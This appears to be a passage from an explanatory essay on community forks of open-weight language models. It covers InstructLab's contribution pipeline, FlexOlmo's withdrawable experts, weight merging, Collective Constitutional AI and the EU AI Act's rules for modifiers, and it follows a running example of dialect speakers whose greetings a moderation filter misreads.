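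The speakers need to put the most work into the tests, because no general tool covers what they objected to. They should run the same test on the parent and the fork, with the same settings and level of compression. They also need a separate safety test, since audits of public forks have found that a fork's stated purpose is a poor guide to its safety.

All of this is easiest to record during training. If the speakers forget to note the parent's version, they can compare their fork with the upstream team's releases to look for the closest match, provided the team has kept the old ones online.

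## Attempts to bring community changes upstream

InstructLab, which Red Hat and IBM launched in 2024, was probably the most direct attempt to merge community changes into an upstream language model. It took examples from contributors instead of weights, published one model in its community series, and stopped taking examples in September 2025. Companies have merged weights successfully, but in the best-known case the company had trained every branch itself. One change from members of the public did reach a commercial model, but as a written principle, without a fork.

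### InstructLab's complaint about forks

By 2024, volunteers had improved many open-weight models, but each improvement produced a separate model. A slide in IBM's *InstructLab and Document AI* (2024) described the result of contributions built on Meta's Llama as "more llamas". According to *InstructLab*, a project description by the industry group AI Alliance, contributions to language models "show up as forks". Users then had to pick the fork that suited them best and couldn't easily extend it. Forks were also expensive to maintain, contributors had to learn how to train a model, and there was no accepted way to review or distribute the results.

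Red Hat and its parent company IBM wanted to combine contributions in a single model that they would rebuild regularly. Red Hat especially invited experts in non-technical fields. One of its stated aims was better alignment, by which it meant answers that are accurate, unbiased and consistent with the values of a model's users and creators. Behavioural fixes therefore fit the project's purpose, although the topics Red Hat suggested ranged from professional law to facts about Beyoncé.

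### From pull request to rebuilt model

A contributor sent a short file of questions and answers, with a second file recording who had written the material and under what licence. RedMonk's *InstructLab* (2024), by an analyst firm whose clients include IBM and Red Hat, called this the model equivalent of a pull request. One contributor, Yanping Liu, sent a skill that teaches a model to give a certain number of synonyms. InstructLab's *Community Model Build Process* also uses a synonyms skill as its example. Such a skill would go through these steps:

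1. The contributor copies the project's taxonomy, a tree of folders arranged by subject, adds at least five examples, and opens a pull request.
2. Reviewers check the examples by hand. A first group screens them and a second group makes the final decision.
3. A "teacher" model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reads the examples in that folder and writes many more like them. If this fails, the pull request goes back to the contributor.
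4. The builders train the base model on the new data, first on knowledge and then on skills. They mix in some data from earlier phases so that the model forgets less.
5. They test the result on general exam questions and on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, where they want an average of about 7.1. Separate tests cover the new skill itself.
6. They publish the new weights on Hugging Face.

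Contributing knowledge took more work than contributing a skill. It required five passages from a document, at least three questions and answers about each passage, and an online repository for the document. The project seems not to have accepted knowledge contributions at first. IBM's *Train open source LLMs with collected knowledge with InstructLab* warned readers, before they created a knowledge entry, that the taxonomy was not accepting such entries.

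The dialect speakers could have followed this process without knowing how to train a model. InstructLab's *Triaging contributions* told reviewers to reject examples that the model could already handle, so the speakers could have made a clear case by showing ten greetings that it misread. But the same guidelines barred toxic or hateful content, and the speakers' examples have to include real insults. Reviewers had to pass anything related to safety to the second group, which might have made an exception.

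The teacher model is a more serious problem. If it knew little of the dialect, it could have turned five good examples into thousands of bad imitations. InstructLab's *Model Card for Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community* explains that the teacher also checked its own output for safety. It might therefore have rejected friendly greetings that it mistook for abuse. The speakers would have been relying on the teacher's judgement of their dialect to correct the upstream model's judgement of it.

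### What the project accepted and built

InstructLab does not appear to have published a count of accepted contributions. People had to copy the taxonomy to contribute to it, and GitHub lists about 1,300 copies. InstructLab's pull request numbers had reached 1,406 by May 2025, but the same numbering also covers issues and routine maintenance. Neither figure measures how many contributions reviewers accepted.

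A copy of InstructLab's taxonomy stored in December 2025 is nearly empty. It contains two knowledge entries, one on the black-capped chickadee and one on Taylor Swift's fans, along with three community skills and eleven files of reasoning examples. Most subjects, including history, religion and philosophy, have no entries. These counts may understate what the project accepted, because maintainers can remove or move entries, and each community build also used a separate file of community data.

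The three skills cover synonyms, rewriting complex text in simpler language, and "inclusion". The inclusion entry cites Wikipedia's articles on the computing terms "blacklist", "whitelist" and "master–slave", so it was presumably about choosing less offensive words. That makes it the closest thing in the tree to a behavioural fix.

The maintainers had said they would retrain the model "at least weekly" and that contributors would see their changes in a model within days. Weekly builds would have produced about 70 models between the launch and September 2025. Hugging Face's *InstructLab* page lists four, along with compressed copies of three of them. Only one, Granite-3.0-8b-lab-community, is labelled as a community model, and its model card describes it as the first release in a series. The project last updated it on 18 December 2024, and none of the others had changed since June.

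Some rebuilds might not appear on the page, because the build instructions tell builders to copy new weights into an existing repository. IBM also said its watsonx.ai service regularly took in updated models from the project. Even so, the dates on the project's page rule out weekly releases there in 2025.

Few people seem to have used the community model. Hugging Face showed 20 recent downloads, compared with about 9,400 for the project's older granite-7b-lab. The model card warns that the community model had no safety alignment, which would be a good reason not to build a product on it. Without that alignment, the release also can't show whether a contributed change would survive later safety training.

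### The refocus on tuning tools

On 2 September 2025, InstructLab (2025) announced that the project would continue "primarily as a framework SDK for model tuning", meaning a set of developer tools for that purpose. The maintainers moved the tools for training and for generating synthetic data into separate projects. They said this would make the parts easier to maintain and let each develop at its own pace. A week later they archived the shared taxonomy tree as read-only, which ended contributions to it.

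Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded changes to InstructLab's core package as late as 12 January 2026. The maintainers have since archived it. The repositories for community coordination and synthetic data are also archived, but the project's original training library remains open.

The maintainers did not cite the cost of rebuilding models, a shortage of contributions or poor results as reasons for the change, so the end of the taxonomy is weak evidence about whether contributed examples can improve a model. It does show that a group contributing this way needs an upstream team that will keep rebuilding the model.

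Seven months before the announcement, Santamaria (2025) described a conflict between two kinds of user. The project had designed its folders and files for people sending contributions upstream, but people tuning a model privately had to follow the same rules. Private users got stuck choosing where in the folder tree to put an entry, although the software that generated the data depended only on whether the entry was knowledge or a skill. Santamaria proposed dropping the tree and making several fields optional, including the one for the entry's creator.

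Other developers pointed out that the tree might help if the collection grew too large for one model, and that Git records who changed each document and when. Those features matter much more when strangers' contributions have to fit together than when a company tunes a model on its own files.

### Adding a module that its owner can withdraw

FlexOlmo keeps each contribution in a separate part of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed it for organisations that want to improve a shared model without handing over their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with several versions of its feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router that chooses which experts process each word.

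Every data owner starts from the same public model. The owner adds a new expert beside the original one, freezes the original, and trains only the new expert and its part of the router. Owners don't have to coordinate, because each expert learns to work alongside the same frozen original. The maintainers can then combine all the experts into one model without training them together.

If *h* is the hidden state for a word, expert *i* turns it into *E*ᵢ(*h*), and the layer's output is

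Σ *p*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*), where *p*ᵢ = exp(*r*ᵢ · *h*) / Σ exp(*r*ⱼ · *h*).

Here *r*ᵢ is a list of numbers representing the kind of text expert *i* is for, and both sums run over the experts the router selects. Suppose three experts have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the owner of the third withdraws. The maintainers delete that expert and its *r*. If no other expert takes its place, the remaining shares become 0.625 and 0.375. The other experts don't need retraining, because none of them learned from the withdrawn data.

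The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active for any one word, on 31 tasks. Adding the independently trained experts to the public model gave an average relative improvement of 41 percent. The combined model also beat earlier merging methods by about 10 percent on average. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

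However, one research team trained all these experts, using datasets it had chosen to stand in for private ones. The experiments therefore show that withdrawal works technically, but they do not test whether rival organisations would contribute. Each expert also adds billions of weights and was trained on far more text than a few thousand posts. A small group would need much less data and computing power to train an adapter.

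One clear advantage of this design over an adapter is that the dialect speakers' expert would come as part of the model, so their forum wouldn't have to load anything. But the expert would help only when the router selected it, and a short greeting may not contain enough dialect for that to happen. If the router selected both their expert and the original, the output would mix the two in proportions nobody had chosen for that post. The tests measured knowledge and skills, so they don't show how well this works when two experts differ on what counts as an insult.

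### Merging weights inside one company

Cohere's technical report on Command A (2025) describes a large production model made by merging. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model. Separate teams then trained copies of it to specialise in areas such as code, maths, safety, and multilingual use. Cohere combined the copies by weighted averaging, repeated the process with specialists trained by reinforcement learning, then trained the merged model further on human preferences.

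This let teams work in parallel, much as programmers do on branches of a software project. Cohere also had every team's data and could ask a team to retrain a specialist model that merged badly, which a maintainer can rarely do with a stranger's fork.

IBM has also merged weights in-house. NVIDIA's *Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct* page lists model merging among the techniques used to make that model, which has the same base as InstructLab's community release. For outside contributions, however, InstructLab retrained the model on data instead of merging weights. The two choices are compatible because a company knows how it trained its own branches but not how outsiders trained theirs.

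Medusa (2025) tries to prevent conflicts by assigning each fork its own parameters before training. In the earlier example with three weights, fork A might get the first and third and fork B the second. If training then changed the weights by (0.4, 0, 0.3) in A and (0, 0.2, 0) in B, adding the two would keep both changes in full. The method can't help with forks that already exist, and it prevents only conflicts over the same weight. Two groups that want opposite ratings for the same greeting still disagree even if their changes are in different weights. Someone also has to decide how many weights each group gets.

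Git-Theta, the extension of Git that Kandpal and colleagues built for models, records each version, so a maintainer can merge a fork and restore the old weights if the merge goes wrong. Removing one contribution is harder after the team has built on it. If the merged model is θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂), subtracting λτ₁ removes the first fork exactly. If the team then trains the merged model further, as Cohere did, the later training will have adapted to both forks, and subtracting λτ₁ could damage the result. The team would have to go back to the version before the merge and repeat everything since.

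None of these merges brought an outside group's behavioural fork into its upstream model. R1 1776 was an obvious candidate, but there is no sign that DeepSeek used it. It may still have happened somewhere, because a company could use an outsider's adapter or examples without announcing it, and a merged model doesn't always contain traces of every parent.

### Public input without a fork

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which, before training a model, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public how it should behave. The experiment built on an Anthropic method in which a model learns to judge and revise its answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution.

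About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, used the online platform Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The process produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, selected those with wide support, and rewrote them as principles for a public constitution. They then trained one model on this constitution and a comparison model on Anthropic's own.

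The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public one emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability and race. It performed about as well as the comparison model in language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the comparison model might refuse, which is encouraging for groups that complain about over-refusal.

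The selection rule limits what a small group can achieve this way. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, then measures consensus by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 40 percent in the other scores 0.36, while one with 65 percent in both scores 0.42. This stops one large group from imposing its view on another. But if the dialect speakers are 1 percent of the population, only about ten of them would be in the sample, too few to form a group. Their statement would succeed only if most other people supported it.

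When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, taken from its Collective Constitutional AI research. Public input thus changed a commercial model, although Anthropic chose which principle to adopt. If it had adopted none, the participants in the research would have had no fork to use instead.

A principle is also less precise than a set of labelled posts. A model could follow an instruction to respect all dialects and still misread a greeting whose meaning it had never learned.

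### What a reviewer can inspect, undo and credit

| Route | What a reviewer can inspect | How to undo a change | Whom the record credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (InstructLab) | The examples and any published synthetic data | Delete the data and rebuild the model | The named author of each entry |
| Module (FlexOlmo) | The model's behaviour with and without the expert | Remove the expert | The expert's owner |
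| Weights (Command A, Git-Theta) | Test results before and after the merge | Restore an earlier version | Whoever the version history or merge recipe names |
| Principles (Collective Constitutional AI) | The principles and the votes | Delete the principle and retrain | The participants as a group |

Data is the easiest contribution to inspect, because a reviewer who knows the dialect can read the posts and object to particular labels. InstructLab weakened this advantage, because a reviewer approved five examples and the model then learned from a much larger set that the teacher model wrote. IBM's service let users see the original examples behind each model, which would help them find who requested a change. To find out why a model had learned something other than the requested change, they would also need the synthetic data.

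A team can also reuse data more easily. Red Hat's *What is InstructLab* lists models that IBM had enhanced with the method, starting from its own Granite, Meta's Llama 2 and a model from Mistral. Retraining takes a lot of computing power, though. Each run for InstructLab's community model used a machine with eight high-end processors.

Modules are the easiest to undo. This protects contributors, who can leave if the upstream team misuses their work, and makes accepting a module less risky for the team. But it could also hurt the dialect speakers, because a maintainer could remove their expert in minutes after someone else complains. Removing the fix would take more effort if the team had trained it into the model's ordinary weights.

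Credit matters for legal reasons as well as fairness. The attribution file for InstructLab's synonyms skill lists a licence that forbids commercial use, although the taxonomy as a whole is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows it. All five community entries in the stored copy list share-alike terms. A reviewer could spot the mismatch quickly because the project required an attribution file for each entry. If a fork were trained on the same material, its weights would contain no readable record of the licence.

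The dialect speakers could offer both their posts for the next training run, with authors and permissions recorded, and an adapter to use until then. The adapter would let the maintainer test the change before paying for a new model, and the posts would still be useful if the maintainer rejected the adapter.

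## Whether forks strengthen oversight or fragment it

Oversight here means that people outside the developer can find faults in a model, show them to others and get them corrected. Forks help most with showing faults, because a working fork is evidence that the model could behave differently. They have a poor record of getting the original model corrected, and each extra fork adds work for testers who have little time for it.

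### The threat of leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. The option to leave can make a complaint more effective, because an organisation that ignores it risks losing the people who made it.

People who leave an open-source software project can take a copy of it with them. Zhou and colleagues cite Wheeler's argument that the threat of a fork can make project leaders attend to problems they would otherwise ignore. Developers sometimes carry out that threat, as most of XFree86's did when they left for X.Org.

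A model's maker may have less to lose from a fork. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg explaining that Meta released Llama openly because wider use would help improve it. A company that thinks this way might count a fork of its model as a success. A departing group may also take little labour with it, since research cited in the same paper shows that people who gather around a model on Hugging Face mostly ask for documentation, support or access, and seldom help to develop it.

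DeepSeek does not seem to have loosened its censorship in response to R1 1776, but it had legal reasons to keep the censorship, so other companies might respond differently to a fork.

A fork can still provide evidence for a complaint. Suppose a maker tells the dialect speakers that its model can't accept their greetings without also letting through abuse. The speakers run the upstream model and their fork on the same 100 greetings and 50 insults, none of which they used in training. The upstream model hides 40 greetings and 45 insults, while the fork hides 10 greetings and the same 45 insults. The maker's claim is wrong, at least for posts like these. If the fork had hidden only 30 insults, the test would have supported the maker's claim.

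Keeping the parent model makes this comparison possible. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) recommend keeping it so that, if a fork produces something harmful, investigators can give the parent the same prompt and see whether the fault was already there. Neither test shows that a fix would survive a merge or the next release.

### How one community checks models

The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA is for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments made there between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then analysed 134 of them closely.

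Members often challenged claims about new models. When someone posted impressive benchmark scores, experienced users pointed out that the tests might favour the model, or described tasks it had failed. The person who made the claim usually responded by running more tests or releasing a better version.

Members also shared work that was too much for one person. After someone tested how compression affected a model, others added results for copies compressed to 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits per weight. The maker of the fine-tune WizardVicunaLM could not afford to train larger versions, so other members donated computing power and trained versions with up to 30 billion weights.

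This is good evidence that volunteers can check one another's forks, but much weaker evidence that they can correct an upstream model. In one discussion, members listed what they wanted from a future version of Google's Gemma, including more languages and less strict content filters. The researchers did not track whether Google acted on the list.

The study probably makes the forum look more attentive than it is. The researchers selected the posts with the most comments on each topic, so they would seldom have seen a fork that everyone ignored. At least half of the commenters in their sample had written only one comment.

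The forum's members may also look for different faults than the dialect speakers do. Many wanted "uncensored" models for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play, and regarded developers' safety filters as paternalistic. Some, though, complained that open models handled other languages and cultures poorly. The dialect speakers could learn from them how to test a compressed model, but would have to write the test for their dialect themselves.

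### What separate forks cost

The clearest drawback of forks is the extra testing. If five groups each publish a fork and four compressed copies of it, there are 25 models to test, because compression alone can bring back behaviour that a fork had removed, as happened with R1 1776. At 20 hours per model, that is 500 hours of work for people who know the communities concerned. Lee, Howison and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA often published compressed models without any standard test of their quality.

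Fixes also tend to stay in the fork where someone made them. Marlin's developers took two years to fix a fault that a fork had already fixed, and Zhou and colleagues note that many forks of forks send changes to other forks but not to the original. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1 percent of the models on Hugging Face receive 99 percent of downloads, so a fix in any of the others reaches few people. Some forks are in that 1 percent, however, so the figure doesn't show that forks in general go unused.

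Hirschman warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation then loses its most persistent critics. One of his examples was parents who move their children from state schools to private ones. There is no direct evidence that this happens with forks. Testing it would require counting complaints before and after a community forked a model.

The argument is stronger for some uses of a model than for others. A speaker who wants help with letters can switch to the fork and has little reason to keep complaining about the original. But installing the fork doesn't change the forum's filter, so speakers still have reason to complain about the filter and can now cite the fork in support.

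Forks don't always divide effort that would otherwise be combined. The software developers Zhou and colleagues interviewed no longer saw hard forks as shameful, and many of their forks served needs that the original project did not. The groups behind different model forks could also share tests without agreeing on weights. A test can stay useful after people stop using the model it was written for, which matters because Hugging Face users tend to switch quickly to newer models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA especially valued tools that worked with many models, and a shared collection of tests would be one.

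### Two groups with opposite complaints

Some forks exist because two communities want different things from the same model. Suppose the dialect's speakers use a word as a greeting, but people have also used it for years to insult a neighbouring minority. The speakers complain that the forum's filter hides too many posts containing the word, and the minority complains that it hides too few.

Before choosing between the two groups, a maintainer should check how much they disagree. Suppose both groups label the same 100 posts. They agree that 60 are harmless greetings and 25 are attacks, and disagree about the other 15, which are mostly jokes. The upstream model hides 30 of the greetings and misses 10 of the attacks, so both groups are right to complain. A better model could correct all 40 mistakes without favouring either group.

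The 15 disputed posts are different. If a model shows *k* of them to everyone, the minority objects to those *k* and the speakers object to the other 15 − *k*. The number of objections is

*k* + (15 − *k*) = 15,

whatever the value of *k*. No merge can satisfy both groups, and neither can training a new model on both groups' data, because the fault is not in the method. A merge could also make the decision by accident. TIES would favour whichever fork had made larger changes to the weights, and averaging might leave the ratings so close to the cut-off that small differences in training decide which posts disappear.

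Seeing who was talking to whom would help the model with some of the 15. For the rest, the maintainer has to choose a remedy. There is little direct evidence about how such conflicts turn out, so the comparison that follows relies on argument.

A majority vote is simple and leaves only one model to test, but the result depends on who votes. If there are 900 dialect speakers and 100 members of the minority, the speakers always win. If everyone on the forum votes, people who have never used the word or been called it will decide. Requiring support from both groups, as the selection rule in Collective Constitutional AI tended to do, would prevent one from overruling the other. But then neither proposal would pass, and the upstream model would go on treating the 15 posts as it does now.

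A setting for each reader works better here. The speakers could choose to see all 15 posts and the minority could choose to see none, so neither group would object to what its own members see. The forum would still need a default for readers who never open the settings, and it would have to make some decisions for everyone, such as whether to suspend a post's author. Settings also require more testing, since ten on/off choices produce 1,024 combinations.

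Permanent forks suit groups that have their own forums. Each group can run the model it prefers if it has volunteers to update its fork with every release. But on a shared forum, the operator still has to choose one version, and the group whose fork isn't chosen is no better off than before.

These remedies work best together. The groups could send upstream the 85 labels they agree on and ask the forum for a reader setting to cover the rest. Samba and Samba-TNG set a precedent for sharing part of the work by staying separate but synchronising their code where the two teams agreed. Combining the remedies would leave the speakers and the minority with a much smaller dispute, and most of the fix would reach everyone who uses the upstream model.

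### Who decides, and who can appeal

The upstream team decides how the released model rates a post, while the forum's operator decides which model to run and how high a rating must be before a post disappears. The speakers control only their fork. They may be complaining to the wrong people, since the operator could load their adapter or have a person review posts in the dialect without waiting for the upstream team.

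If the upstream team rejects the speakers' change, the speakers usually can't appeal to anyone above the team. A fork is the one response that doesn't need the team's permission, but it works as an appeal only if someone with influence, such as the forum's operator, is willing to adopt it.

The minority needs a way to appeal too. If the upstream team accepts the speakers' change, people who never saw the pull request may start seeing insults that the filter used to hide. A fair process would let them object without training their own fork. The team would have to publish its reasons and test results, and keep the previous version so it could reverse the change. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the objection, with help from people who know how both groups use the word.

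The forum can restore a hidden greeting within minutes of an appeal, but that doesn't change how the model rates the next one. If the forum recorded successful appeals, the upstream team could use them as test cases. The record would have to include appeals from people who wanted a post hidden as well as from people who wanted theirs restored, or it would favour the people who post.

### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

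The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

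The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took the view that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The dialect speakers are nowhere near that. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. A fork has the same number of weights as its parent, so only the amount of text matters. Suppose the speakers train on 5,000 posts of 50 word fragments each, three times over, and the original model learned from 15 trillion fragments. Their share is

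(5,000 × 50 × 3) / 15,000,000,000,000 = 0.00000005,

or one part in 20 million. To reach a third, they would need 5 trillion fragments.

Modifiers who don't know the original figure and can't estimate it instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Those who cross the threshold generally have to document only their own change. If the original model poses systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for such models.

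| Situation | Who has a model provider's duties, on the Commission's view |
|---|---|
| The speakers publish their small fine-tune | The upstream maker, for the original model; the speakers gain none |
| A group's fine-tuning exceeds the one-third threshold | That group, for its change |
| A consortium has a model built for it and releases it | Usually the consortium's coordinator |
| The upstream maker trains its own model on the speakers' posts | The upstream maker |
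| A customer fine-tunes a closed model through its maker's service | Decided case by case; control of the weights may matter |

The European Commission repeated the one-third test in an FAQ that was online in April 2026. It called the test "primarily forward-looking", because few modifications yet meet it. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the law firm COBALT, postponed some of the Act's deadlines. The one-third figure comes from the guidelines, not the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have revised it since.

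Enforcement has changed more. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information, described in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will base enforcement on them, but that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

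The one-third test reduces the burden on small groups, but it can leave nobody responsible for a dangerous change. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. The original provider didn't make the change and may not know about it. If the organisation doesn't count as a provider either, nobody has to assess the new risk. They point out that even a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply, which is consistent with experiments on safety training.

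They propose keeping the one-third test and adding a short assessment of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if either the test or the assessment showed a major change. In their view, a change that reduces several risks and increases one should not count as substantial if the reduced risks matter most to the model's purpose. Applying this to the disputed word would restart the original argument, because the speakers would say that the filter's main risk is silencing people unfairly, while the minority would say that it is letting abuse through.

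Hacker and Holweg also argue that people can acquire a provider's duties by putting their own name on someone else's model, and that using an invented name would avoid this. The Commission's guidelines on modifiers contain no such rule. If courts adopted it, groups might hesitate to put their names on a fork, even though a maintainer needs to know who made it. They also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model could be liable for defects as a manufacturer under the EU's revised product liability rules.

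How someone uses a fork can matter more than how its makers trained it. On Hacker and Holweg's reading, an employer who screened job applicants with the speakers' fork would become the provider of a high-risk AI system, no matter how little computation was used to train the fork. The July amendment postponed the main duties for such systems until December 2027.

Sites that host forks have few duties under these rules. CERRE (2025), a regulation think tank, notes that the Act is largely built around a single line of responsibility from model to system to user, and barely covers platforms that host many models. Such a platform could warn everyone who had downloaded a faulty fork, while the fork's makers may have no way to reach them.

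Merging a fix back would make responsibility clearer. The Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model, so an upstream maker that trained on the speakers' posts would be responsible for the result. This gives the maker a reason to test the change carefully, but also a reason to refuse it, since leaving the change in a fork places no burden on the maker.

### What outsiders can do about a closed model

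Outsiders can send the maker of a closed model tests, training data and complaints, but they can't maintain a fork of weights they don't have. Some makers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, but the customers never receive the weights, so the fine-tuned model lasts only as long as the maker keeps offering it. The dialect speakers can leave only by switching to another model, and their threat to do so is weak unless a rival handles their dialect better.

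They could fine-tune an open-weight model on their posts to show that the posts can correct this kind of fault. That would support their case without proving it, because the same data can affect two models very differently.

Testing is also harder when the model can change without notice. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA had turned to open models after unannounced updates to a closed service broke their work. The speakers might show in March that a closed model misreads 40 of 100 greetings, then find in April that the number has changed, with no old version to compare it with. They should save every output with its date and settings, since those may be their only record of the model's earlier behaviour.
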